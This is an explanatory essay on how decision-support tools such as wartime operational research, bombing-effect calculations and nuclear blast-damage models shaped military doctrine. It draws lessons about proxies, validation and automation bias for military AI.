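# How decision-support tools reshaped military doctrine, and what their history suggests for AI

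## Military doctrine and the tools that inform it

Military doctrine is the set of principles that an armed force teaches and expects its members to follow, whether through manuals or habit. It covers tasks as varied as protecting a convoy, searching a house and drawing up a plan in a headquarters. Since the Second World War, armed forces have based part of their doctrine on statistics of past operations, scoring systems, databases, computer models and now machine learning. Staffs have used these tools to decide what to attack, what to buy and whether they were winning. Some tools exposed mistakes in doctrine, while others introduced a designer's assumption that people stopped questioning once it became doctrine. Some of these cases ended in failure.

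### What doctrine is and who writes it

Holley (2004), in *Technology and Military Doctrine*, defined doctrine as whatever an armed force has officially approved for teaching about how to carry out a military task. Holley, a historian and major general in the US Air Force Reserve, distinguished it from strategy, which concerns what to do. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) adds a qualification that NATO shares, that doctrine is "authoritative but requires judgment in application". Commanders may therefore depart from most of what a manual prescribes, but not from certain parts, such as the format of a call for medical evacuation or the control measures that keep units from firing on each other.

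In the US Army, the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, generally writes doctrine on broad subjects, and specialist centres for branches such as artillery write the more detailed doctrine. The Secretary of the Army approves the result. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues the joint doctrine that the services share. Tritten observed in *Naval Perspectives for Military Doctrine Development* that some services have instead kept their doctrine unwritten and decentralised, and that the US Navy had no central command for publishing doctrine until it set up the Naval Doctrine Command.

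Holley divided the making of doctrine into three phases. Staff first collect records of combat, manoeuvres, tests and war games. They then formulate a general rule, deliberately looking for cases that contradict it, and finally disseminate it. Holley thought the search for contradictions was among the least developed parts of the process in military practice. He also insisted that experience is useful to an institution only once someone has recorded it. A tool that determines what gets recorded therefore also limits what doctrine writers can later learn.

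Doctrine changes slowly and irregularly. The US Army's main operations manual went through 22 editions between 1905 and 2019, about one every five years, with a gap of sixteen years between 1923 and 1939. The Army estimates that a change can take up to five years to spread through the whole force. Pressure from the war in Ukraine has shortened the cycle somewhat. According to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve 'drone dominance'* (2026), units now receive new drones first, and their experience then guides quick changes to the manuals.

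Doctrine writers have also begun to use AI. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes writers at Fort Leavenworth using language models to find historical examples and start drafts, under a rule that humans review every line. In one case, a model based a test question on an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test caught the error only because they knew the subject.

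### Doctrine without a manual

In *The Nature of Military Doctrine* (The Strategy Bridge, 2017), Aaron Jackson, lead author of six joint manuals for the Australian Defence Force, defined doctrine as a tangible representation of a military's beliefs about its own activities. By that definition, a syllabus or a habit of buying one kind of equipment over another can be doctrine.

The best evidence that habit guides much of a military staff's work comes from inside a headquarters. Søren Sjøgren, a Danish officer and researcher, followed a multinational NATO division through a one-year training cycle and conducted 33 interviews with commanders, staff officers and doctrine writers outside it. In *What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine* (2023), Sjøgren reported no instance of a staff officer in the headquarters reading or consulting written doctrine. Officers followed standard operating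 procedures in their daily work and knew the principles of doctrine from courses, exercises and experience. The study covered a single division in training, and a headquarters at war might behave differently.

Sjøgren also found a weakness in how such habits are tested. One general said that circumstances override doctrine, so a commander must send tanks through a forest in single file if the situation demands it. Asked whether they had ever seen such an order, the general said no, because exercises follow scripts with fixed training objectives. Such exercises can only confirm what the participants already do. Sjøgren cites the French army, which validated its doctrine this way before the Second World War.

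Keith Bickel, writing about the US Marine Corps and its wars against guerrillas, used the distinction between formal and informal doctrine to explain why manuals lag behind new ways of fighting. Tools can also change informal doctrine without anyone revising a manual, through something as small as a column in a report form, a default setting or a monthly target. Holley warned that doctrine can harden into dogma, and "hardening" is a useful name for how a tool's assumption becomes a rule that people follow without checking it.

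### From operational research to AI

A decision-support tool is any method or system, even a table on paper, that turns data into an estimate, score, warning or recommendation for a person who decides. Morse and Kimball, two founders of operations research, were strict about leaving the decision to that person. In *Methods of Operations Research* (1951), a textbook that grew out of work for the US Navy, they held that the analyst should supply the quantitative part of a decision and the executive should make it, after also weighing politics, morale, tradition and other factors that are hard to quantify.

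Operational research (operations research in American usage) is the scientific study of military operations using data from those operations. It began in Britain just before the Second World War. The official history *Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* dates the formation of the RAF's Stanmore Research Section to August and September 1939. Early work there dealt with the radar reporting system, and later sections had their best-known successes helping Coastal Command fight submarines. The method could also overturn what instructors taught, as in early 1943, when operational researchers showed that the lessons Holley, then a sergeant, was giving air gunners were faulty.

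Systems analysis, which Robert McNamara's staff brought into the Pentagon in the 1960s, compares military options by cost and modelled effect. Operational research had mostly studied operations already under way, but systems analysts often had to compare forces that did not yet exist, so their conclusions depended more on models and less on events. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, the institute where much of this work took place, recognised the danger early. Alchian and Kessel (1954), in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, warned that in the conditions of the time such studies could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft. Quade (1966), in *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis*, included choosing a measure of effectiveness and handling unquantifiable factors among the pitfalls.

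Computers then made the tools faster and larger. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates modern decision-support systems, software that processes data through a model to assist a decision-maker, to the 1970s. Early systems relied on elaborate decision trees that experts wrote by hand. Newer ones learn patterns from data. An AI decision-support system is one whose outputs come wholly or partly from such machine-learned models. It may pick out vehicles in drone footage, or draft and rank courses of action, the alternative plans that a military staff prepares and compares for its commander. Wood and colleagues object to the blanket term "AI" because a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another.

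The change from written rules to learned ones affects how people can check a tool. A reader can find and dispute the assumption in a hand-written rule, but a learned model's assumptions lie largely in its training data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that such systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that combat data is scarce.

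Military enthusiasm for measurement has risen and fallen over this period. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, traced these swings in a 2014 history of "operations assessment", the practice of measuring progress in war. Demand for measures rose when progress was hard to see, above all in wars against insurgents. Armed forces have thus relied most on numbers in the wars where numbers were least able to settle whether they were making progress.

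### How a measure becomes a belief

Tools change doctrine in three steps. People first measure what the tool can take as input, then prioritize whatever improves that measure. In time they come to believe the measure shows how the war is going, and they teach accordingly.

Suppose a battalion must make a town safer. Safety is hard to observe, so the staff score each patrol by the number of houses it searches. The report form has a box for houses searched but none for what residents told the patrol. Leaders then notice that an afternoon spent with one frightened family scores one, while a quick pass through an apartment block scores forty. Patrols move to the dense streets near the base and visit the outlying road, where the ambushes happen, less often. Without anyone lying or miscounting, the monthly chart rises for half a year and the commander briefs that the town is under control. The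 next battalion arrives trained in rapid searches because they appeared to work.

The number of houses searched is a proxy, a countable stand-in for a result that is hard to observe. Proxies are unavoidable, and a good one can prevent a bad decision. Morse and Kimball describe a nearly year-long British argument over whether to keep putting anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The guns shot down the attacker in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which made them look like a waste. But they were there to protect ships, so the right measure was how many ships survived. Analysts compared ships that fired with ships that did not and found that gunfire spoiled the enemy's aim enough to cut the chance of sinking by more than half.

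Validation means checking a tool's outputs against what happened in the world. For the invented battalion, it would mean comparing the search score with something the patrols don't produce, such as attacks on residents or the number of people who travel after dark. Validation needs honest records, and Holley gives an example of how they can be lost. During a fleet exercise that King George V was watching, the gunners shot so badly at a radio-controlled target aircraft that its controller deliberately crashed it into the sea so that the King would not see it fly through the fleet unharmed.

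Tools that deal with events that have never happened, or that nobody wants to see happen, may be impossible to validate fully. A red team, a group assigned to attack a plan or its assumptions, can help by showing that an assumption is doubtful, though it cannot supply the missing facts.

Validation is also harder when acting on a tool's output changes the data the tool uses next, creating a feedback loop. If software sends the battalion's patrols to streets where earlier patrols found weapons, more searches there will turn up more weapons. The software will then recommend those streets again, while streets that no one searches will look clean. The staff could break the loop by sending a few patrols to streets chosen at random, though the patrols would find fewer weapons that month.

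Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes these problems worse. An officer may dismiss a shopkeeper's warning about a street because the screen marks the street as quiet. CSET adds that language models can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations by presenting them confidently, and that whole organisations can over-rely on a system because it seems easy to use. Older tools had a similar problem, since people are also less likely to question a printed table or a neat chart.

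### Wrong tools and wrong uses

A tool can fail because its outputs are wrong even for the job its designers intended. A sound tool can also do harm when people use it for something else. The battalion's count of houses may be accurate and useful for working out how many patrols a district needs, but the staff make a mistake when they read it as a measure of safety.

Morse and Kimball's account of the magnetic airborne detector shows how much a tool's value can depend on how it is used. The device let an aircraft sense a submerged submarine, but only from about 100 yards. Crews spent thousands of hours searching the North Atlantic with it and found nothing. Analysts then had aircraft with the same equipment patrol the narrow Straits of Gibraltar, which German submarines were passing underwater by day. Within two months the patrols had made two contacts that led to sinkings. A third followed,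 and no submarine tried the passage again for more than six months.

Measures can also mislead outside the situations they suit. *Inadequacy of Cost per 'Kill' as Measure of Effectiveness*, published in *Operations Research* in 1957, addressed a common way of comparing parts of a defence system. Cost per kill suits many situations in which the parts do not affect one another, but it can mislead when they do. For example, if fighters drive bombers into the range of missile batteries, the missiles are credited with the kills and the fighters look expensive. Jackson makes a similar point about manuals, citing the attempt to apply the 2006 US counterinsurgency manual in Afghanistan after it had succeeded in Iraq.

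Better data or a better model can fix an inaccurate tool, but neither helps when people use the tool to answer the wrong question. Greater accuracy may even make that misuse more persuasive. The two faults often occur together, and which did more damage is a matter of judgement. Motive can complicate that judgement further. CNA found that some recent commanders had chosen measures to support the message they wanted policymakers and the public to hear.

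### How the cases were chosen

Six historical cases and two current ones show the three steps in practice, from British operational research in the Second World War to AI systems that rank targets and language models that draft plans. Each case had to have a documented tool, a documented effect on doctrine or practice, and some evidence of whether anyone checked the tool against events. This last kind of evidence is thinnest for the current systems because, as Wood and colleagues point out, militaries keep many details of their design secret.

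These conditions favour famous failures, because a disaster brings an inquiry and an inquiry produces documents. A supply forecast that is roughly right for twenty years produces almost none, so it will not appear in a collection like this one. Secrecy also distorts the sample, in a direction that is hard to guess. Morse and Kimball expected that many of the most instructive examples of their work would never reach the open literature. The cases can show how a tool's assumption becomes fixed and what allowed people to catch it or miss it, but they overstate how often tools fail. Nobody has the full count of tools in use needed to work out the true rate.

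## British operational research against submarines and cities, 1941 to 1945

In 1941 two Royal Air Force commands asked scientists how much of their bombing did any good. Coastal Command hunted German submarines, known as U-boats, and Bomber Command attacked Germany. The scientists found that crews in both commands were achieving far less than they believed. Coastal Command changed its methods of attack and could then count submarines to see whether the changes had worked. Bomber Command could not hit factories at night, so it turned to bombing whole towns in the hope of breaking the German will to work, which nobody in Britain could measure.

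### Setting the depth charge

Aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, bombs that explode underwater after a delay or at a chosen depth. For the first two years of the war, crews usually set them for 100 to 150 feet. According to Lancaster University, planners chose this setting by estimating how long a U-boat had to dive between sighting the aircraft and the explosion, and how deep it could get in that time.

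The physicist P. M. S. Blackett headed Coastal Command's operational research section when it formed in June 1941. His colleague E. J. Williams analysed the attacks made up to that August in a paper that the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) ranks among the classics of the subject. About 1 per cent of attacks had definitely sunk the submarine, another 2.5 per cent had probably sunk it, and 15 per cent had caused some damage.

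Williams then looked at what crews could see when they attacked. In about 40 per cent of cases the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than a quarter of a minute. A submarine's position becomes less certain the longer it is under, and Williams estimated that a visible or just-submerged boat was about ten times as good a target as one that had been under for longer. Out of 100 attacks, the 40 good targets carry a total weight of 400 and the other 60 a total weight of 60. On those figures, about 87 per cent of the possible kills lay among the visible or just-submerged boats.

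The standard setting was nearly useless against those boats. Experiments suggested that the ordinary 250-pound charge was lethal only within 15 to 20 feet, so a charge exploding at 100 feet threatened a U-boat between roughly 80 and 120 feet down but did not harm one on the surface. The planners' rule made sense for a submarine that had dived early, but crews had little chance of hitting such a submarine anyway.

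Practice changed slowly, because the charges then in use could not explode at depths of less than 100 feet. A firing mechanism that worked at 25 feet did not arrive until July 1942. The section also pressed for a stronger explosive. The chance of catching a U-boat inside the lethal sphere rises with the cube of the radius, so increasing the radius by 20 per cent would make an attack about 75 per cent deadlier. But the Admiralty controlled the supply and gave torpedoes priority, and charges with the stronger explosive did not reach Coastal Command until April 1942.

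Photographs of attacks on submarines showed typical errors of 50 to 60 yards along the line of attack, not the 20 yards or so that aircrew claimed and the Air Staff believed. When the section plotted all the photographed attacks on one diagram, the centre of the pattern lay some 60 yards ahead of the conning tower. Pilots had learned from training and tactical instructions to aim ahead to allow for the submarine's movement, but they were aiming too far ahead. The section also recommended dropping charges 100 feet apart instead of 36, predicting that kills would rise from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks, and Coastal Command agreed in March 1943.

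Results at sea bore out the scientists' work over several years. An attack on a visible U-boat was lethal 2 or 3 per cent of the time in 1941 and about 40 per cent of the time in 1944. The British record shows no sudden jump like the one HistoryNet reports for the Americans, whose air attacks it says instantly became five times as effective with a 25-foot depth setting. Explosives, aiming, spacing and bombsights all changed in the same period, so nobody can say how much of the British gain came from depth alone. The scientists were too pessimistic about the one visual low-level bombsight that turned out to work, and they expected more from night searches than crews ever achieved. Wartime estimates of sinkings were also somewhat high. But the section could check its latest prediction against the result of each new attack.

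### The Butt report

Bomber Command had started with a doctrine of precision bombing. In September 1940 Sir Richard Peirse, then vice-chief of the air staff, assured Winston Churchill that British night bombing was effective because crews planned their attacks and kept bombing a target until they had knocked it out. Sir Charles Portal, who ran Bomber Command until that October and the whole air force afterwards, was less confident. *Opening of the Strategic Offensive*, from the first volume of the British official history, records his warning that average crews could be sure of finding only three of the ten main aircraft-industry targets, even in moonlight.

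Churchill's scientific adviser, the physicist Frederick Lindemann (Lord Cherwell), heard doubts about the accuracy of night bombing and asked D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat, to investigate. In the first half of August 1941, Butt examined 633 photographs that night bombers had taken in June and July over what their crews believed to be the target. He compared the ground in each picture with the place the crew claimed to have attacked, and counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles. This was a generous test, since a circle of that radius covers more than 75 square miles, much of it open country.

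One in three of the aircraft whose crews reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The share was two in three over the French ports and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Across all targets, it was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen on moonless nights. About a third of the bombers sent out never claimed to have attacked, so only about two in nine of all those that took off had got within five miles of their target.

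Butt acknowledged that nearly half the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing, and that a banking aircraft or a late flare could mislead whoever plotted them. Bomber Command's senior officers raised further objections. Peirse, by now its commander, thought the figures were inconsistent with the damage "known to have been achieved". Air Vice-Marshal Saundby pointed to bad weather and to a sample of only a tenth of all sorties, and suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least. Sir Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in February 1942, later thought commanders gave the cameras to their best crews, which would mean Butt had overstated the force's accuracy.

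None of this could justify the old doctrine. Even if the true figure for the Ruhr had been double Butt's, four crews in five would still have been more than five miles from their targets. On the night of 1 October 1941, when the targets were Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, observers reported British bombers over 27 other places, from Aachen to Chemnitz. Bomber Command's scientists studied navigators' records for 178 sorties that year and found that on 61 per cent the navigator never fixed the aircraft's position in flight.

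Butt's work had an immediate good effect. Portal thought the numbers might be quite inaccurate but accepted that navigation was perhaps the force's greatest operational problem, and Bomber Command set up its own operational research section in September. Better navigation aids would take time, and until they came the air force needed a target that crews could find.

### The Coventry yardstick

A town was such a target, because bombs that missed a factory there would still hit the town. Portal had pointed out in July 1940 that bombs which missed an isolated factory would "hit nothing else of importance".

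To work out how many bombers the new policy needed, the Air Ministry's planners studied the German raids on Britain. They compiled an "index of activity" for bombed towns, meant to capture physical damage and absence from work through fear or fatigue. On the night of 14 November 1940, Coventry received about one ton of bombs for every 800 inhabitants. Its index fell by 63 per cent the next morning and took 35 days to recover. The planners assumed that if further raids came before a town recovered, its activity would reach zero after the fourth or fifth raid and could not recover after the sixth.

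Forty-three German towns held 15 million people, so one Coventry-sized raid on each every month would require 18,750 tons of bombs. If a quarter of aircraft attacked the target, Bomber Command would have to carry 75,000 tons. At three tons an aircraft, that meant 25,000 sorties a month, or 250 squadrons flying a hundred sorties each. With 16 aircraft to a squadron, Bomber Command would need 4,000 heavy bombers. In September 1941 Portal told Churchill that such a force could break Germany in six months.

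The weak step was the assumption about repeated raids, since the planners had data on how a town recovered from one raid and almost none on the effects of six. Churchill objected more broadly that the war so far had shown that people greatly exaggerated the effects of bombing, and that the German raids had strengthened the British. Portal replied on 2 October that informed opinion considered German morale much more vulnerable than British morale. Five days later Churchill recalled that the Air Staff's pre-war estimates had led the government to provide hundreds of thousands of hospital beds for air-raid casualties, though Britain never needed more than 6,000. He supported building the bomber force but disliked unbounded confidence in it, and "still more expressing that confidence in terms of arithmetic".

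### Cherwell's paper and its critics

On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to make the morale of German civilians its main target. Within weeks the policy was in doubt. The navy wanted long-range aircraft for the Atlantic, Singapore had fallen, and Sir Stafford Cripps, a new member of the Cabinet, told Parliament that the government was reviewing its use of heavy bombers. Cherwell responded to these doubts in his minute to Churchill of 30 March 1942, later known as the "dehousing" paper.

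Cherwell based his estimate on raids on Birmingham, Hull and other towns, where each ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area had on average demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would fly about 14 sorties on average before it was lost, carrying three tons each time. It would therefore drop about 40 tons in all, enough to make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, which together could drop 400,000 tons. If half of that fell on built-up areas, it would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. The 58 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants held 22 million people. Cherwell concluded that Bomber Command could make most of them homeless, about a third of all Germans.

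Cherwell still had to show that destroying houses would lead to surrender. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their home more than having friends or even relatives killed. Hull had shown signs of strain with only a tenth of its houses demolished, and by his estimate Bomber Command could do ten times as much harm to each of the 58 towns. He wrote that there seemed little doubt this would break the people's spirit.

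Sir Henry Tizard, scientific adviser to the air staff, checked Cherwell's calculation line by line on 20 April. The production programme, less the aircraft promised to Coastal Command, came to 8,115 bombers, and factories usually delivered about 85 per cent of a programme. Cherwell had also assumed that every bomber would fly until the Germans shot it down, which would leave the force no bigger at the end than at the beginning. Tizard doubted that crews could find the towns easily and assumed that a quarter of the bombs would hit built-up areas.

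| Step | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers delivered by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Tons lifted | 400,000 | about 200,000 |
| Share hitting built-up areas | one half | one quarter |
| Tons hitting built-up areas | 200,000 | 50,000 at most |
| Effect on each town, compared with the raids on Hull | 10 times | 3 or 4 times |

By Tizard's figures, Cherwell had overestimated the weight of bombs reaching German towns by a factor of four. The later, more famous factors are larger and refer to houses destroyed. According to Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard*, Tizard thought Cherwell's estimate of houses destroyed was five times too high, Blackett thought six, and the post-war survey showed ten. That account is hostile, and Tizard's memorandum is better evidence of what he argued at the time.

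The multiplication was also at fault. *Opening of the Strategic Offensive* notes that 40 tons need not make 40 times as many people homeless as one ton, because later bombs fall partly on ruins. If each Hull-sized attack destroyed a tenth of the houses still standing, ten attacks would destroy about 65 per cent of the town's houses, whereas simple multiplication would give 100 per cent.

Cherwell conceded the point about the numbers but did not change his conclusion. He told Tizard that he had used the round figure of 10,000 bombers "partly to save the Prime Minister the trouble of making arithmetical calculations", and that three or four times the damage done to Hull would still be catastrophic. Tizard agreed that it would be very damaging and did not object in principle to bombing towns, but he doubted that it would be decisive without something like the 4,000 bombers of the earlier plan.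 He argued that a smaller effort might fail in Germany while Britain lost the war at sea. Because the policy was so risky, he wanted proof that success was very probable, not merely possible. Blackett, who had moved from Coastal Command to the Admiralty that January, likewise argued that Bomber Command should do much more against the U-boats.

Both critics disputed how many bombs would arrive, but Cherwell's weakest claim was about the bombs' effect on people, for which evidence was available. The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, part of the Canadian air force's official history, reports that closer study of the towns Cherwell had cited found no panic, either from a single raid or from a series. Raids had reduced production in Hull and Birmingham by no more than 5 per cent. An officer who had studied Bristol first concluded that workers' morale was easier to damage than factory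 buildings, but reversed that judgement because morale had recovered so quickly.

Portal and Harris were unmoved. They preferred reports from prisoners, neutral newspapers and agents, which suggested that bombing could severely strain German morale if it brought the horrors of war home to enough civilians. Those reports were about Germany, unlike the Hull figures. But the whole estimate rested on British towns. Its supporters accepted data from those towns on houses destroyed per ton of bombs, then disregarded the same towns when the evidence on morale went against them.

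In April 1942 the government sought an independent opinion from a judge, Mr Justice Singleton, on what bombing would achieve over six, twelve and eighteen months. Singleton could not determine how much production the German raids had cost Britain, or whether they had seriously hurt morale, so he had no baseline for a forecast. His report was vague enough for the First Sea Lord to quote it in favour of the navy, and Portal observed that it proved nothing.

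### Acres as the measure of success

With the argument deadlocked, Bomber Command's leaders looked for a demonstration. On the night of 28 March, two days before Cherwell's minute, 234 aircraft had attacked Lübeck, an old Baltic port with narrow streets, timbered houses and few defences. They carried 303 tons of bombs, destroyed 1,425 buildings and made 15,000 people homeless, or about 50 people per ton. Cherwell's figures, halved to allow for bombs that missed, imply 50 to 100 people per ton. Bomber Command had therefore just reached the bottom of the range Cherwell expected across urban Germany, on a clear night and against about the most inflammable town it could find.

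Four raids on Rostock followed in late April and destroyed 70 per cent of the old town. Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, wrote that community life there was practically at an end. The Heinkel aircraft works, the main industrial target, was back at full production within three days.

On 30 May Harris gathered training crews and reserves to send about a thousand bombers to Cologne, and photographs showed heavy damage to about a third of the city. He used the result as an argument in a minute to Churchill that June, observing that destroying a single submarine at sea took some 7,000 hours of flying, about the same as destroying a third of Cologne in one night. *Opening of the Strategic Offensive* suggests that the comparison may not have been fair. It counted flying hours but left out how each result affected the enemy's ability to fight. Britain relied on shipping, so sinking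 a U-boat was clearly valuable, but the value of destroying a third of Cologne depended on the theory that Harris was trying to prove.

Bomber Command's scientists had inherited a similar measure. When Peirse asked for a research section in August 1941, he wanted to know how to get more bombs on the target for each aircraft lost. The section later defined "efficiency" as the share of aircraft sent out that attacked the target area, judged by bombing photographs, and other units used daylight reconnaissance to map the damage. These measures were sound and improved tactics. They could show whether the command was getting better at burning towns, but not whether burning towns was shortening the war.

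Another drawback of acreage was that a bad raid could score well on it. During one later attack on Berlin, according to the Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*, only five of 468 plotted photographs were within three miles of the aiming point. Berlin was so large that the bombers still destroyed 2,115 houses and 13 industrial works. By November 1943 Harris was promising that the British and Americans could wreck Berlin "from end to end" while losing 400 to 500 aircraft, and that Germany would lose the war as a result.

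### What the bombing achieved

Post-war assessments rejected the theory that bombing would end German resistance by breaking morale. Webster and Frankland (1961), in the official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, called the hope that Germans would stop resisting under heavy bombing "completely abortive". Armaments production rose sharply during 1943 under Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the output lost to bombing was small compared with that rise. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* found that German morale had fallen but that people kept working while they had the means to do so. It still concluded that Allied air power had been decisive in western Europe, though the Allies might have used it better.

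Noble Frankland, who flew as a Bomber Command navigator and later wrote the official history with Sir Charles Webster, said that the bombing offensive contributed very little to victory until July 1944 and a very great deal after that. He was speaking at a symposium published as the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993). He blamed the poor early results on bad intelligence, a small force and weak navigation, but above all on a flawed doctrine that had neglected the need to win command of the air first. The campaign killed 55,000 aircrew and between 300,000 and a million people in Germany.

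That record should be judged against Britain's alternatives. In 1942 Britain had no army on the Continent and no early prospect of landing one. Bombers were the only force that could strike Germany directly, and Frankland argued that without them Germany would have been immune from the consequences of its actions. Harris and Churchill both remembered the trenches of the First World War and feared repeating them. The bombing also tied down German resources. Singleton had predicted that it would hold back fighters and occupy large numbers of men on guns, searchlights and air-raid precautions, a benefit that did not depend on breaking German morale.

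Bombing accuracy also improved, though later than Cherwell needed. Gee, a radio aid that let navigators work out their position from the timing of pulses sent by ground stations, entered service in March 1942. In its first five months, 29 per cent of aircraft sent to German inland targets outside the Ruhr attacked the target area, compared with 23 per cent before. Most of those targets were beyond Gee's range, so it helped only on the way. The result was still much closer to Tizard's figure of a quarter than to Cherwell's figure of a half. Oboe, which used two ground stations to measure an aircraft's distance and tell the crew when to release, was far more precise. It could guide only one aircraft at a time, so Bomber Command's scientists proposed using it to drop markers for the rest to aim at. In the first half of 1943 they judged raids marked this way at least three times as effective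 as those led by marker crews before Oboe. In 1944 Oboe helped crews hit bridges, railway centres and coastal guns before the Normandy landings.

The evidence from 1943 did not favour a simple alternative to area bombing either. Webster and Frankland concluded that precision attacks and the bombing of selected industries achieved less overall than area bombing in that period. Unescorted American daylight bombers suffered such heavy losses over Germany that they had to cut back their operations.

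### Whether the sum made the policy

Butt's photographs changed policy by ending the belief that crews could hit factories at night, and the plan based on the bombing of Coventry followed within weeks. Cherwell's minute came too late to have that kind of influence. In September 1940 Portal had proposed answering German raids by bombing twenty German towns indiscriminately. The Air Staff had its 4,000-bomber plan a year later, and the directive on morale came six weeks before Cherwell's minute.

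*Opening of the Strategic Offensive* finds little new in Cherwell's minute and says its calculations looked probable only to people who already believed in the policy. It nevertheless argues that the minute mattered a great deal. Cherwell had more influence with Churchill than Tizard did, and the minute came when the navy and parts of Parliament were pressing to take bombers away. It helped to protect a decision that the Air Staff had already made. *The area bombing of Germany in World War II* (1997), published in an operational research journal, reaches the compatible view that the misapplication of operational research partly "validated" the campaign. The article also asks how independent Bomber Command's scientists could be under a commander as convinced of area bombing as Harris. It finds that where civilian researchers did prevail, they moved bombers to precise targets, first against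 the U-boats and later in support of the Normandy landings.

No calculation settled the argument over resources. In September 1942 Churchill told the air secretary that Bomber Command must grow from 32 operational squadrons to 50 by the end of the year. It missed that date, but the expansion went ahead. *Opening of the Strategic Offensive* attributes the expansion to the confidence that the year's raids had restored and to better news from other fronts.

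## Nuclear damage calculations that left out fire

British wartime experience had shown that spreading fires could damage a town far more than high explosive did. In August 1945, the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki started fires that burned nearly all the buildings they damaged. American planners nevertheless counted only blast when they calculated what nuclear weapons would do to the Soviet Union. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, has written the main history of this omission. *City on Fire* (Eden, 2004) argued that leaving out fire let planners demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. The calculations predicted blast damage accurately, and against some targets only blast mattered. But planners and officials came to treat blast damage as the total damage a weapon would do.

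### From vulnerability number to damage expectancy

A nuclear explosion in the air sends out a wave of compressed air with violent winds behind it. Engineers measure the wave's strength by its overpressure, which is the rise above normal air pressure in pounds per square inch (psi). Overpressure crushes buildings, and the winds drag them apart.

By the early 1950s, "physical vulnerability" analysts in Air Force intelligence could predict blast damage well, according to *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. They gave each kind of target a vulnerability number for how much blast it could withstand, a letter showing whether overpressure or wind was more likely to wreck it, and a digit that allowed for the longer-lasting blast of larger weapons. From this code a planner could work out the pressure that gave a 50 per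 cent chance of a stated level of damage, such as "severe" or "moderate". Blast tables then gave the distance at which a particular weapon would produce that pressure. The planner compared that distance with the weapon's likely miss distance to estimate the probability of destroying the target.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, applied the method from outside government in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (2001), using vulnerability numbers for Soviet missile silos from a 1989 NATO handbook. In one case, the damage radius of a 300-kiloton warhead (equivalent to 300,000 tons of TNT) was only slightly larger than the missile's expected miss distance of about 91 metres. Leaving out fire was correct for silos, because a warhead had to land almost on top of one to wreck it and a fire burning for miles around would have made no difference.

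Planners calculated damage expectancy by multiplying the chances that a weapon would survive an enemy attack before launch, reach its target, and destroy the target when it exploded. If those chances are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 for a hypothetical factory complex, one weapon has a 0.65 chance of destroying it and a 0.35 chance of failing. If weapons succeed or fail independently, two have a 0.12 chance of both failing, so the chance of destruction is 0.88 with two weapons and 0.96 with three. If the war plan requires a 0.9 chance of destruction, planners must assign three weapons to the factory.

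If fire destroys whatever the blast spares, the chance that a detonation destroys the factory rises to 1.0. One weapon then has a 0.81 chance of destroying the factory, and two have a 0.96 chance. The third weapon is no longer necessary, so a hundred such factories require 200 weapons instead of 300. But if the plan required only an 85 per cent chance of destruction, each factory would need two weapons with or without fire.

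Planners left out fire mainly because nobody could be sure it would spread. In the example, fire need not be certain to matter. If it destroyed only half of the targets that blast had spared, the last probability would be 0.9 and two weapons would still meet the requirement.

| Weapons sent | Blast only | Fire destroys half of what blast spares | Fire destroys all that blast spares |
|---|---|---|---|
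| 1 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Leaving out an uncertain effect amounts to estimating it at zero, the lowest estimate possible. A cautious planner could still defend leaving out fire, because heavy rain might stop fires from spreading after both explosions, and two weapons would then have only a 0.88 probability of destroying the target. A commander who had to guarantee 90 per cent in any weather had a reason to send a third weapon, while one who wanted 90 per cent on average did not. Counting blast alone makes a target less likely to survive, but it understates how many people an attack would kill and overstates how many weapons a country needs.

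### How planners came to ignore fire

CISAC's *Whole World on Fire*, a summary of Eden's book of that name by the Stanford centre where she worked, traces the Air Force's skill in predicting blast to its doctrine of precision bombing. That doctrine focused attention on particular structures and what it took to knock them down. Eden calls the resulting habit an "organizational frame", meaning an organisation's settled way of defining and solving problems. As analysts became better at predicting blast, they more readily treated new questions as questions about blast.

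The choice of experts strengthened the habit of leaving out fire. Harold Brode, a physicist who spent the first decades of his career studying nuclear blast, recalled in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that civil engineers who knew how structures respond to sudden loads had important roles in early targeting work, but no comparable experts on fire took part.

The data was also slanted toward blast. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey sent investigators to Hiroshima and Nagasaki with instructions to relate the damage to blast. Brode noted that in several reports the investigators complained that fire damage made the blast damage harder to assess. They still recorded the fires in detail, so the information was available.

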